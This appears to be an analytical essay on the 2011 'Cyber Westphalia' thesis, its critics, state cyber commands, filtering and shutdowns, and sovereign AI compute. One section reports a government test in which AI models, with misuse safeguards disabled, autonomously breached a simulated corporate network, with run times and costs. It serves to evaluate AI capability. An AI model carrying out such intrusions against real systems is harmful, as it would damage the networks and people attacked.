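# The "Cyber Westphalia" Thesis and AI Sovereignty

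## The 2011 argument that states will build borders in cyberspace

In *Rise of a Cybered Westphalian Age*, Chris Demchak and Peter Dombrowski (2011) argued that states would build sovereign borders in cyberspace, much as European states hardened their territorial borders after 1648. They argued that serious cyber attacks would push governments to build these borders and that nothing in the technology of the internet would prevent it. This order of recognised and defended state borders in cyberspace is called Cyber Westphalia, a term Demchak used in 2017 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

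A cyber border consists of all the technical, legal and institutional controls a state uses to decide what data and connections may enter or leave its territory. In *Borders in Cyberspace*, Hulvey and Simmons (2025) count content removal, website blocking and routing infrastructure among these controls.

Demchak is a political scientist and former Army Reserve officer whom the U.S. Naval War College lists as its Grace M. Hopper Professor of Cyber Security. Dombrowski was a professor of strategy at the same college when the article came out in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, a U.S. Air Force journal. The article does not discuss artificial intelligence. Demchak and other writers connected it to AI years later.

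### The view they opposed

In the 1990s, many people who wrote about the internet saw it as a place beyond the reach of governments. The best-known statement of this view is *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* by John Perry Barlow (1996), a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Barlow told the governments of the industrial world that cyberspace lay outside their borders and that they had no sovereignty there. He called it "an act of nature" that grew through the collective actions of its users. He wrote that governments in seven countries, including China, Germany and the United States, were already putting up "guard posts", but he expected these to fail once digital media covered the world.

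The American defence establishment held a more sober version, classing cyberspace as a global commons, a space such as the high seas that no state owns and all may use. Redden and Hughes (2011) report in *Defense Planning Paradigms and the Global Commons* that the Defense Department counted outer space, international waters and airspace, and cyberspace as commons. Assured access to them was a top priority for US forces in 2010. In January of that year, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton declared American support for "a single internet" with equal access for all of humanity (speech reprinted by the USC US-China Institute). A 2014 article published by Air University still described cyberspace as having no borders and falling under no nation's sovereignty.

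Demchak and Dombrowski thought both versions mistook a passing phase for a permanent condition. They describe a frontier as a thinly governed place where people extract value at little cost. As more people come to depend on it, they argue, some users take what they want in ways that damage what everyone else can produce there, and those with the most to lose organise to control their share. They compare the internet of 2011 with the American prairie of the 1800s, shortly before it was fenced. In a note, they add that railroads extended their control to the towns along their lines because storekeepers there were gouging passengers.

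### The comparison with 1648

Westphalian sovereignty is the principle that each state has exclusive authority over its own territory. In the conventional account, it comes from the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties of Münster and Osnabrück that ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, although historians dispute how much the treaties had to do with it. Demchak and Dombrowski accept the conventional account but treat the peace as a "proof of concept" and mainly emphasise what followed. Over the next 362 years, by their count, neighbouring states adjusted to one another, recognised one another's territory, and grew richer and more stable behind increasingly fixed borders. States that tolerated fewer ungoverned areas within their territory became stronger and harder to destroy.

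So the comparison is with a slow process, in which recognition by other states came late. That fits awkwardly with the dates the paper gives.

Their argument for expecting the same process online has five premises. The numbering is not theirs.

### Premise 1: a remote attack can do strategic harm

Stuxnet, which security researchers found in June 2010, was a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It spread among Windows computers, partly on infected USB drives, and stayed inactive on machines without a particular kind of Siemens industrial control software. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz used that software. There the worm interfered with the centrifuges, reportedly destroying about 1,000, while sending normal readings to the operators. Its origin was still an open question in early 2011. Journalists later traced it to the United States and Israel,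 neither of which has openly admitted to it.

Governments already knew about online espionage, theft and vandalism. Attackers had knocked out Estonian government and banking services in 2007, and from 2008 investigators had uncovered large thefts of national data. According to Demchak and Dombrowski, nobody could tell whether such attacks would ever amount to strategic harm. Stuxnet convinced them that they could, because someone had wrecked machinery from far away, in a plant that was not connected to the internet. The same method might reach oil pipelines, dam turbines and power stations. Such an attacker can choose the size of its organisation, its distance from the target and the precision of its attack, and can take as long as it likes.

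"Rise of a Cybered Westphalian Age" calls the new condition "cybered conflict", meaning a conflict of national significance whose outcome could not have come about without cyber means. Cyber war is a narrower term for conflict that is wholly technological and could in principle take place inside a network. By this definition, an ordinary war can be a cybered conflict if a hacked air-defence system decides it, but a thousand website defacements are not.

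Stuxnet is good evidence that code can break machines. The article also cites 1.6 billion attacks a month on the US Congress and government agencies, and a survey by Symantec, which sells security software, that found 75 percent of companies across 27 countries had suffered a cyber attack, at an average cost of $2 million. These figures are weaker evidence, and neither measures strategic harm. The loss of "whole energy systems at once" was a projection from one sabotaged plant.

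### Premise 2: states that cannot protect their citizens and economies lose authority

Demchak and Dombrowski treat the modern state as a very large organisation, and large organisations try either to absorb sources of uncertainty around them or to push them away. A state has a further reason to act. If it cannot protect the industries and services on which growth depends, the people who control them begin to doubt its capacity to govern. Its leaders will then turn to a familiar remedy. States already check passports and customs papers at their borders, and filtering data there looks like the next step.

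"Rise of a Cybered Westphalian Age" cites changes in legislation as support for its argument. In the early 2000s, governments mostly dealt with symptoms at home. American rules limited what a cardholder could lose to online fraud, German law made citizens responsible if they failed to stop criminals from taking over their personal computers, and Australia placed duties on internet service providers. None of these measures affected attackers abroad. Then in 2008 Sweden passed a law allowing the state to monitor all internet traffic entering or leaving the country, and the law survived strong opposition from privacy advocates. China had encouraged "patriotic" hackers to use their skills against foreigners and now had to police the use of those skills at home.

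Governments will plausibly want more control for these reasons, but the argument does not yet show why they should exercise it at the border. They could also pay for better software or make vendors liable for bad code.

### Premise 3: borders raise the attacker's costs

The paper's practical argument is that borders make attacks harder. Without them, an attacker in one country can strike many others by sending data. If a border stops the data, the attacker has to send people, which costs more and takes more coordination, and every journey and every recruit gives a security service a chance to notice something. Unlike hijacked computers, human agents at a distance may lie, defect or make mistakes, so the attacking organisation has to find ways of checking on them. The organisation also recovers from failure more slowly. The paper borrows the term "work factor" from the security researcher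 John Mallery for the total burden on an attacker, measured in computation, money, cognitive difficulty and risk. A good defence raises the attacker's work factor and lowers the defender's.

Borders also benefit states collectively. If an attacker can reach only a few countries at a time, the others remain unharmed and can help their allies.

Demchak and Dombrowski wisely limit the claim to the great majority of attackers, those without exceptional skills, because Stuxnet itself fits the premise awkwardly. It entered its target on a hand-carried drive, where no filter on an international cable would have caught it. The plant's isolation arguably worked as a border and made the attack so expensive. If so, the example shows that a well-funded state will pay to get across such a border.

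### Premise 4: borders are feasible

The claim has technical, psychological and institutional parts. The technical part, which is the most detailed, replies directly to Barlow that cyberspace is not an act of nature. People built it, and unlike the sea or the air, it can be "unmade". Each connection belongs to a firm or agency that maintains it. A government can give orders to these owners, and to the people who write the software, lay the cable and pay for the electricity.

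One of the two mechanisms Demchak and Dombrowski describe is filtering. A government routes the cable that carries foreign traffic through an extra set of computers, which compare the data with patterns the state has forbidden, delete what matches and send on the rest. The internet looks the same to users as before because the deleted material never appears. They think the connection could even run faster than before with enough investment in fast cables and servers.

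The other mechanism is source tagging, a rule that data must carry proof of its origin before it may pass. The paper compares this to requiring a car to broadcast its identification number, licence and weight at every motorway exit, and letting the road's owner force it onto another road.

"Rise of a Cybered Westphalian Age" used China as its example. China's controls depended on routing traffic between more than a billion people and the rest of the world through only three main gateways, in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. The paper took China as evidence that such controls could operate without users noticing, and inferred that every state had the technical means to build a border. The inference is a little hasty, because a country whose traffic crosses the border on many cables with many owners would first have to gather that traffic together or put a filter on each cable.

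"Rise of a Cybered Westphalian Age" also makes a psychological argument that citizens know borders, accept them and feel safer behind them, and that people already expect governments to punish those who harm them online. The paper specifies that it means control at the edge of the country, not control of everything that happens inside a democracy. It supports the psychological argument with history and social theory rather than surveys of internet users.

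The institutional part of the argument is stronger. Most states give the defence of the frontier to the military and the protection of people inside it to the police, a division the paper traces to the Westphalian settlement. Cyber attacks make this division hard to apply. Stuxnet was a matter for the police if a criminal gang wrote it and for the armed forces if a state did, and in 2011 nobody could say which. With a recognised border in cyberspace, officials would know whose job it was to respond. The border would also mark off a third kind of space, the online counterpart of a failed state, where international organisations could try to contain the damage.

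### Premise 5: states will act separately, without intending a new order

In Demchak and Dombrowski's account, a Westphalian internet can emerge without any government wanting one. Each state responds to the threats it sees with laws for its own territory, each small step makes the next one easier, and other states watch and adjust. Demchak and Dombrowski call the path "meandering" and the outcome inevitable. Borders can also constrain allies. European governments, they suggest, may want one partly to restrain American pre-emptive operations that could harm Europeans.

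The main alternative was an international regime, a common set of rules with some means of enforcing them. "Rise of a Cybered Westphalian Age" argues that this would come too slowly. A regime would also need a reliable way to identify rule-breakers, which the internet of the time did not provide.

According to the paper, states have a motive to build borders in cyberspace, would benefit from them and have the means to build them. These premises make borders likely, but not "inevitable." Whether states build them also depends on the drawbacks, and the paper includes little about those beyond a remark that most forms of commerce thrive on order.

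### Three kinds of border

By 2011 Demchak and Dombrowski could point to three models already in use.

China's "all points" model aimed at information both coming in from abroad and circulating at home. Besides controlling the gateways, the state regulated telecom companies and made internet providers liable for what their users looked at, and citizens censored themselves and one another. The paper cites estimates of 40,000 internet police, who in 2009 shut down about 7,000 websites and arrested 3,500 people, and of another 30,000 people working part-time to steer online discussions away from sensitive subjects. China was also building a network on IPv6, a format with enough addresses for every machine to have its own. This would let the state trace any transaction to the device it came from without going through private firms.

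Australia, and to some extent Germany, followed the "key firm" model, in which the government regulates large telecom companies fairly loosely and asks them to stop theft and malicious software without interfering with the flow of information. "Rise of a Cybered Westphalian Age" treats Sweden's monitoring law as a sign that this model was drifting towards national security.

The United States supplied the model of the "cyber command", a military organisation that defends, and often attacks, through computer networks. CENTCOM (2010) dates the creation of US Cyber Command to May 2010 and reports an agreement on cybersecurity between the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security that October. The command's initial task was to protect only military networks. Demchak and Dombrowski read the agreement as a step towards protecting the whole country, because it provided for the military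 to help Homeland Security in a cyber catastrophe. They also stress that one general ran both the command and the National Security Agency, the main American agency for electronic intelligence, and so was in charge of attack, defence and intelligence collection. They considered this necessary because an attack that spreads through complex systems may move too fast for anyone who waits for it to arrive.

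### Why a cyber command counts as the marker of a border

"Rise of a Cybered Westphalian Age" treats the creation of a cyber command as the "singular marker" of an emerging border. The argument is that armies defend territory against threats to a nation's survival, so a state that publicly assigns a military unit to cyberspace is announcing that it owns something there, that the threat to it may be existential, and that it will use force to protect it. The announcement counts even if other states have not recognised the claim. By this measure, the United States had begun to build a border, even though China and Australia were well ahead of it in controlling what passed over their networks.

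Oddly, China, which has the most complete controls in the world, scores lower than a country that filtered very little. The article's main text says China has not publicly named its equivalent units as defenders of the nation, but a note reports that China publicly announced a cyber warfare unit in 2010 in response to the American one. More seriously, having a cyber command is different from having a border. A state can have military hackers and let almost any data through, or it can have civilians filter everything. Testing the thesis requires looking for both a command and a border.

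### Predictions that can be checked

Demchak and Dombrowski commit themselves to at least three forecasts.

1. Other states will imitate US Cyber Command. Armies have copied leading armies since the Second World War, and the authors expect the vast majority of nations to end up with something that "looks and acts like" a national cyber command, whatever its name. South Korea already had one, after a large attack in July 2009. Britain and France were strengthening central agencies, and the Baltic states wanted NATO to guarantee their security online. The authors also allow for "security equivalents", which makes the forecast easier to satisfy.

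2. States will answer for attacks launched from their territory, whether or not they approved or directed them. Once borders exist, hostile data must have come from some state's soil. If that state will neither stop the attack nor let the victim reach in and stop it, others may presume that it supports the attackers, and conditions much like the onset of war exist. For this to work, defenders must be able to trace traffic to its origin. The authors expect a combination of encryption, centrally controlled identifiers for machines and users, and biometric checks.

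3. States will settle their borders in cyberspace by formal agreement, "in the near future", and all states will accept the result.

The third forecast is hard to reconcile with the rest. On the same page, the authors dismiss an international regime partly because it could take decades to build. The two claims can be reconciled if the agreement comes after national borders, since it would then only ratify them, and the borders would make it possible to identify offenders. A regime that came first would have to police an internet on which nobody can do so. Elsewhere the authors do expect norms to emerge piecemeal, "state by state, region by region, coalition by coalition". But it is still hard to see how all states could accept an agreement in the near future, especially when the authors' own precedent took more than three centuries to mature.

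Some early readers left out the agreement. The Wilson Quarterly's *How Stuxnet Changed the World*, a one-page summary from summer 2011, took the article to mean that there was no more hope of governing the internet through a new international arrangement, and added that even countries that did not want cyber borders would have to build them. In 2014 Demchak and Dombrowski published a revised version as a book chapter. They kept their definition of cybered conflict and still dated the new order from Stuxnet, but the chapter's subtitle, *The Coming Decades*, suggests a longer wait.

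## Objections to the argument, and what has happened since 2011

### The treaties of 1648

Many historians doubt that the Peace of Westphalia created a system of sovereign states. Andreas Osiander argues in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2001) that the treaties contain no general principle of sovereignty and deal largely with the internal affairs of the Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of several hundred territories in central Europe. Its princes kept powers over their lands that most of them already had, but still had to obey the Empire's laws and courts. They could ally with foreign states, but not against the Empire. In Osiander's view, later writers read their own idea of the state into the 1648 treaties.

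The political scientist Stephen Krasner had already argued in *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999) that rulers endorse non-interference as a principle and break it when doing so benefits them. The Westphalian treaties also restricted what rulers could do at home. For example, a prince who changed his religion could no longer force his subjects to change theirs.

Most of these objections do not defeat the 2011 argument, because it depends on borders hardening over the following centuries, which did happen, whenever it began. Henning Lahmann, an international lawyer who knows the historians' objections, still finds the "Westphalian" label appropriate in *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace* (2021), since people generally see the treaties as the foundation of modern sovereignty.

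The objection still weakens the argument. If the Westphalian treaties did not settle who ruled where, they are no precedent for the forecast that states will fix their borders in cyberspace by formal agreement. And if firm borders came mainly from the tax offices, railways and conscript armies of later centuries, they depended on what states were able to do, so the comparison holds only if states can now control networks as they learned to control land.

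The same history can also support the opposite conclusion. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who studies internet governance, describes early sovereignty as one authority replacing many small princes, whose territories had become too small for trade and communication. By that logic, a global network calls for something larger than the nation-state. Richard Hill, a former official of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, compares today's internet governance to feudal Europe, where church, cities, guilds and kings all claimed authority over the same places. In *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, his review of a book by Mueller, he argues that the state won there because it offered a clear hierarchy. Both accounts are plausible, and neither depends on the terms of the 1648 treaties.

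### Whether cyberspace has territory

Mueller is the most persistent critic of the idea that states can be sovereign online. He set out his position in *Against Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2019) and in a keynote at a cyber norms conference the following year. He accepts that every computer and cable is in some state's territory, but argues that when these machines work together, they create a shared virtual space that no state fully controls. He calls this space a global commons. Its technical standards are open to anyone, and non-governmental bodies assign its names and addresses.

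Mueller also denies that the internet is fragmenting. All its networks exchange data using the Internet Protocol, a common format for addressing and sending data. He thinks the internet would fragment only if the world split between incompatible protocols, and he sees no sign of that. Blocking a website does not change the shared protocol. He calls what states are doing "alignment", meaning that they are trying to make authority over networks match national jurisdictions.

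Mueller considers alignment both inevitable and impossible, a contradiction he calls the "jurisdictional paradox". Sovereignty means supreme and exclusive authority, so a state that wants it online must either cut its connections and rule an isolated network or try to make its own rules bind everyone. His example of the second is the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which applies to companies wherever they are based. A few American businesses blocked European visitors, but the law became close to a world standard because most multinationals complied and ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, had to change how it handled registration records.

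Much of this is compatible with the 2011 article. The border that Demchak and Dombrowski describe filters traffic without changing the protocol, so Mueller would call it alignment, which he agrees states will attempt. His main disagreement with them is over whether partial control counts as sovereignty. Mueller's standard seems too strict, because smugglers cross land borders every day and the states on either side are still considered sovereign.

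Johannes Thumfart made a similar point in a book on the liberal internet. In passages that Mueller quotes, Thumfart asks how absolute a state's monopoly on violence has ever been, and defines a sovereign power as one that other sovereign powers recognise. In an open letter published by the Internet Governance Project, Mueller replied that Thumfart had left out the word "legitimate", and that a robbery does not disprove the state's monopoly on legitimate force. He added that governments recognise states such as Iran or Russia because those states already control their territory.

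Mueller makes the stronger argument in that exchange, but his answer also helps Demchak and Dombrowski, who likewise expect states to establish control first and win recognition later. In the same letter, he grants that states could technically impose sovereignty on cyberspace but objects that the result would be an economic and technical disaster. He therefore accepts the premise that borders are feasible, which leaves the question of how much harm they would do.

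James Lewis, an American technology policy analyst, thinks governments can limit the economic harm of extending sovereignty over cyberspace. In *Piecemeal Measures Regulate Cyberspace* (2017), he argues that the infrastructure lies on national territory and that states have found they can control it, even though the speed of data gives the illusion that there are no borders. They do so piecemeal, through rules on data protection, hate speech and intellectual property, and most never announce that they are extending sovereignty. Lewis calls fears of "balkanization" groundless, because governments know that breaking global connectivity would hurt their own economies.

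Hill adds that the supposedly stateless institutions are also located in some state's territory. ICANN is a Californian non-profit company subject to American law and courts, and a person convicted of cybercrime goes to a physical prison. Lewis and Hill argue persuasively that states can govern the parts of the network they host. Several governments have gone further than Lewis expects, and Mueller's warning about cost still applies to them.

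### Whether a border would stop an attack

Stuxnet entered Natanz on a USB stick, so a network border could not have stopped it. Some security specialists scorned the article from the start. On the security mailing list Dailydave, Hawkes (2011) noted that the article used Stuxnet to justify dividing the internet along territorial lines, and called it an insight into how poorly old strategic thinking had adapted.

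Demchak and Dombrowski acknowledge that disconnection will never again guarantee safety, since any device that someone carries in can bring an infection with it. They reply that borders would still increase the effort an attacker needs. A courier could sabotage one plant, but some mass attacks would become impossible without moving large numbers of people into each country. That is a reasonable answer, provided that the border actually stops the data.

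China's border controls mostly do not protect it from cyberattacks. Lahmann points out that the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering foreign traffic, filters content to keep out foreign ideas and does nothing to shield the country from American cyber operations. Some of China's controls may even weaken its security, because they obstruct HTTPS, the encrypted form of ordinary web traffic. This is a more serious problem for the 2011 argument than the USB stick, because the article used China to show that borders are feasible, and China's success at censorship doesn't show that a border can stop attacks.

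### What automation does to the attacker's costs

In the 2011 argument, an attacker's costs come largely from the people needed, and AI has since made the skilled work much cheaper. The evidence comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

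Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months building and securing the network. It saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and make or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulations.

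The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model extra access. An alert defender might have caught some of these intrusions, and defenders can use AI too.

A more basic limit of the test is that the simulation contained no border, so the results cannot show whether one would have kept the models out. The AI Security Institute says its simulated networks start at the point where an attacker already has initial access. No traffic had to pass a national gateway, and nobody had to carry a drive into a building.

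They do bear on the argument indirectly, because Demchak and Dombrowski limited their claim to attackers without exceptionally advanced skills. If such skills cost a few hundred dollars, many more attackers can afford them, and the claim will cover fewer attackers. A border filter will probably also do badly against an attacker that can write new tools for each attempt.

Attacking a physically isolated target still requires a courier or an insider, even with AI models, and recruiting one is risky. As the remote part of an attack gets easier, the human part accounts for more of the total effort. Automation may therefore weaken borders that only filter traffic while making physical separation more valuable. Separation is also more expensive than filtering, and it is the policy that comes closest to Mueller's digital island.

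### Whether a cyber command marks a border

Lahmann's account of American practice suggests that a cyber command is not always the sign of a border that the 2011 article took it to be. He uses "cyber-Westphalia" for the approach of China, Russia and Iran, which try to control their own parts of the network, and contrasts it with the "cyber imperialism" he attributes to the United States and its closest allies. A third group of states holds that respect for sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace. Demchak and Dombrowski had expected a single order that would include everyone, with the United States among its founders.

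American officials accept that equipment has a location. But in Lahmann's reading, they think that sovereignty depends on effective control and that nobody reliably controls what happens inside connected networks, so sovereignty gives a state little protection there. US military doctrine divides cyberspace into "blue" areas that the United States protects for itself and its partners, "red" areas that an adversary owns or controls, and "gray" areas that are neither. In 2018 the United States announced a policy of "persistent engagement", under which Cyber Command operates continuously in foreign networks to stop attacks before they reach American ones.

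That November, during the US midterm elections, the command cut off internet access at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation in St Petersburg known for online influence campaigns. Lahmann notes that the command did not try to justify the operation under international law. Earlier that year, the British attorney general had said that international law has no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace.

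Demchak and Dombrowski can reply that they foresaw this, since they wrote that large, vulnerable states would have to disrupt attacks "far forward". But this reply weakens their use of cyber commands as a sign of border-building. If a cyber command may work at home or abroad, its existence does not show whether a state is building its own border or ignoring those of other states. A Westphalian order also requires restraint. A government that claims its own networks while entering those of other states fits Krasner's account of organised hypocrisy better than it fits such an order.

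Lahmann acknowledges that Russia, like the United States, persistently targets foreign networks, and he mentions a suggestion that China has avoided physical separation because it prefers to stay on the offensive. He finds it unusual that the United States defends the practice in public.

States' reach into foreign networks and their building of digital borders may also reinforce each other. In 2019 Russia passed a "sovereign internet" law to prepare for physically separating Russian networks from the rest of the world. Officials presented it as a response to the aggressive American cyber strategy of September 2018. Lahmann reports that observers expected the law mainly to increase censorship and surveillance at home, so the official explanation may be partly a pretext. Still, a state building a border in response to another state's cyber command is close to the process that Demchak and Dombrowski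 described.

### Cyber commands since 2011

The forecast that other states would imitate US Cyber Command has been fairly accurate. Germany and France created military cyber commands in 2017, and Britain announced its National Cyber Force in 2020. Dozens of states now have something similar, but they are not the vast majority of nations unless civilian agencies count as "security equivalents".

China no longer ranks behind the United States by the article's measure, as it oddly did before. In April 2024 it announced a Cyberspace Force. Its defence ministry said that developing the force would help strengthen the country's cyber border defences, which is closer to the article's own language than most governments have come.

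Countries that copied the organisation have not always copied the doctrine. Lahmann finds that Britain, Australia and New Zealand described their strategies in more defensive terms than the United States did, while Canada moved closer to the American approach with a 2019 law authorising "active cyber operations" against foreign targets.

### Filtering and shutdowns

States have also built more of the controls that make up a border. Besides Russia's law, Iran has taken steps to separate its domestic network from the internet. Democracies have mostly used regulation, as Lewis observed of Germany, Australia and France. Even the United States, which filtered very little in 2011, began to impose controls at its border. According to Mueller, the first Trump administration withdrew the licences of Chinese telecom firms, refused to let a new cable come ashore because one partner had Chinese capital,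 and tried to ban the apps WeChat and TikTok. He thought talk of a "Great Firewall of America" had some basis.

China's and Russia's motives fit the 2011 argument less well. Jiang Mianheng, vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for a national network independent of the internet in 2000, ten years before Stuxnet became public. Lahmann traces China's insistence on sovereignty to the treaties that foreign powers forced on it in the nineteenth century, and Russia's to the collapse of the Soviet Union. Both governments worry about ideas as well as malicious code. In 2017 Demchak herself told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Cyber Westphalia was coming to reflect authoritarian preferences.

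Shutdowns are the most extreme form of state control over the internet. Iran cut most of its population off from the global internet in June 2025, during its war with Israel, and again in January 2026, during mass protests. The Taliban disconnected almost all of Afghanistan for about two days in the autumn of 2025. Russian regions repeatedly switched off mobile internet that year, which officials said was a defence against Ukrainian drones. The authorities also began drawing up lists of approved sites that would keep working during shutdowns.

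These cases show that some governments will accept heavy economic losses, at least for a while. Lewis, confident in commercial self-interest, did not allow for this. The cases are weaker evidence for the border Demchak and Dombrowski had in mind, which would stop hostile traffic so that citizens could use the network safely. In Afghanistan and during Iran's protests, the governments stopped citizens from using the network. Russia's mobile shutdowns took place region by region inside the country, far from any international gateway.

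### Negotiations at the United Nations

Governments have agreed that sovereignty applies online. Lewis dates the change to a 2013 report by a UN group of government experts, which concluded that international law, the UN Charter and national sovereignty all apply to cyberspace. The General Assembly endorsed the report. A second report in 2015 confirmed that states have jurisdiction over the information technology infrastructure on their territory, and said they should not knowingly let others use that territory for wrongful cyber acts. This resembles the forecast that states would be held responsible for attacks launched from their territory, but the norm is voluntary. The American position is also in tension with it because, as Lahmann notes, it is hard to hold a state responsible for networks that nobody can control.

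Progress since then has been slow. Another expert group failed to agree on a report in 2017. A working group open to all UN members finished in July 2025 by agreeing to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which was due to start in 2026. Its members can discuss how existing law applies and whether they need new rules, but they have not agreed on a binding treaty about state conduct. The UN adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, and dozens of governments signed it in Hanoi the following October. That treaty covers criminal investigations and evidence sharing, and includes an article protecting each state's sovereignty, but it does not determine what data may cross a border.

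*Structural Causes and Cyber Effects* (Forsyth and Pope, 2014) also argued that international order in cyberspace was inevitable, but for a different reason. It blamed the lack of rules on American predominance, since a state without rivals has little reason to restrain itself. Once several great powers had to live with the consequences of one another's actions, they would have "no good choice but to cooperate". Several great powers are now rivals, but so far their cooperation has produced only principles, voluntary norms and a forum for further talks. Demchak and Dombrowski were right that national controls would come before any settlement. However, they expected the settlement "in the near future", and fifteen years later no treaty defines a border in cyberspace.

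## Sovereign AI and national control of computing power

Sovereign AI is a state's control over the AI it depends on. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, divide this control into four parts: data, compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models), the models themselves, and norms, meaning the rules and values that the models follow. They treat sovereignty as a matter of degree and express it as an index:

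S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

D, C, M and N run from 0 to 1 and measure a state's control of data, compute, models and norms. The weights add up to 1 and reflect the government's priorities. Control of each part rises with spending, with diminishing returns. Control of models also gets a bonus, θDC, where θ measures how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. Because D and C are multiplied, a country with plenty of data but no compute gets no bonus.

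Governments have different reasons for wanting each part. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that South Korea's interest in models grew after OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed between Korea and Japan. Countries that depend on foreign companies may also find their access restricted or revoked when relations change, according to CSET's *Securing the Future of Trusted Semiconductor Supply Chains*.

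Data localisation is a narrower policy that requires companies to store data inside the country, but as Singh and Sengupta point out, foreign firms may still manage and read that data. Compute nationalism covers policies meant to put compute under national control or to deny it to rivals. A state can practise it and still depend on foreign models, and one state's compute nationalism can make sovereign AI harder for other states to achieve.

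### Location, operator and chips

Compute is the best-measured part of AI sovereignty. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu propose three tests: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They applied the tests to nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70 percent of the global market.

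ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips. The United States had 26 of the regions with AI chips, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one.

Counting hubs by operator gives a different result. American companies ran 87 AI hubs worldwide, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. If the two counts cover the same regions, at least 61 of those hubs were outside the United States. When Hawkins and colleagues required both a domestic location and a domestic operator, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified. Their census left out smaller local providers, which they note may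 matter in their home markets.

The chip test is even harder to pass. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The United States therefore passes if the test is about who designs the chips, but largely fails if it is about who makes them.

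Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) finds the same split between companies and territory across the whole supply chain. Swiss companies hold nine positions in it, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov add that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to establish government control.

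### The study of 775 data centres

The most detailed evidence on operators comes from Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", then checked the sources by hand. They found 775 projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided the cloud service. Few projects published their computing capacity, so they used reported investment as a substitute. This totalled $360 billion, including projects that were only planned.

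American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48 percent of the investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value was 56 percent. Domestic operators accounted for 11 percent of all value. Every AI project that disclosed its graphics chips used American-designed chips.

The operator's nationality matters because a state can claim authority over its own companies abroad. Both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues call such a claim a "jurisdictional hook" and distinguish it from control. The host country also has a claim, and the outcome depends on what each state can enforce and whether the company cooperates.

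They then make a bolder estimate, that the US government could claim authority over about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity. An industry survey put 54 percent of that capacity on American soil, and the estimate assumes that American companies operate 48 percent of the rest (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48).

This estimate is rough. No operator could be found for 36 percent of the investment value, and Chinese projects are probably underreported. The paper's figure for the share of value operated by foreign companies, about 53 percent, appears to include Chinese companies running data centres in China. Without them it is about 49 percent. Searching for "sovereign" projects may also have favoured those that governments advertised.

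The age of the data is a bigger problem. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, and companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026 alone, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The finding that data centres on national soil often have foreign operators is more reliable than any of the percentages.

### American and Chinese shares

Estimates of computing power show a wide gap between the United States and China. The cloud census doesn't capture this gap, with 26 regions in the United States and 22 in China. As OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges, the method records whether a type of chip is available at a location, not how many there are.

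Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to work out where chips end up. The newest figure for the first half of 2026 comes from a Taiwanese news report on the same research, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* aims to count all the computing power China can use.

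| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Location, compute acquired in the first half of 2026 | 78% | no separate figure | 何 |
| Owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Use, including rented and smuggled compute | no estimate | about an eighth | ChinaTalk |

The Chinese figures differ mostly because they measure different things. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk includes both and estimates the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The amount of smuggled compute is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, but the true number could be less than half or more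 than double that estimate.

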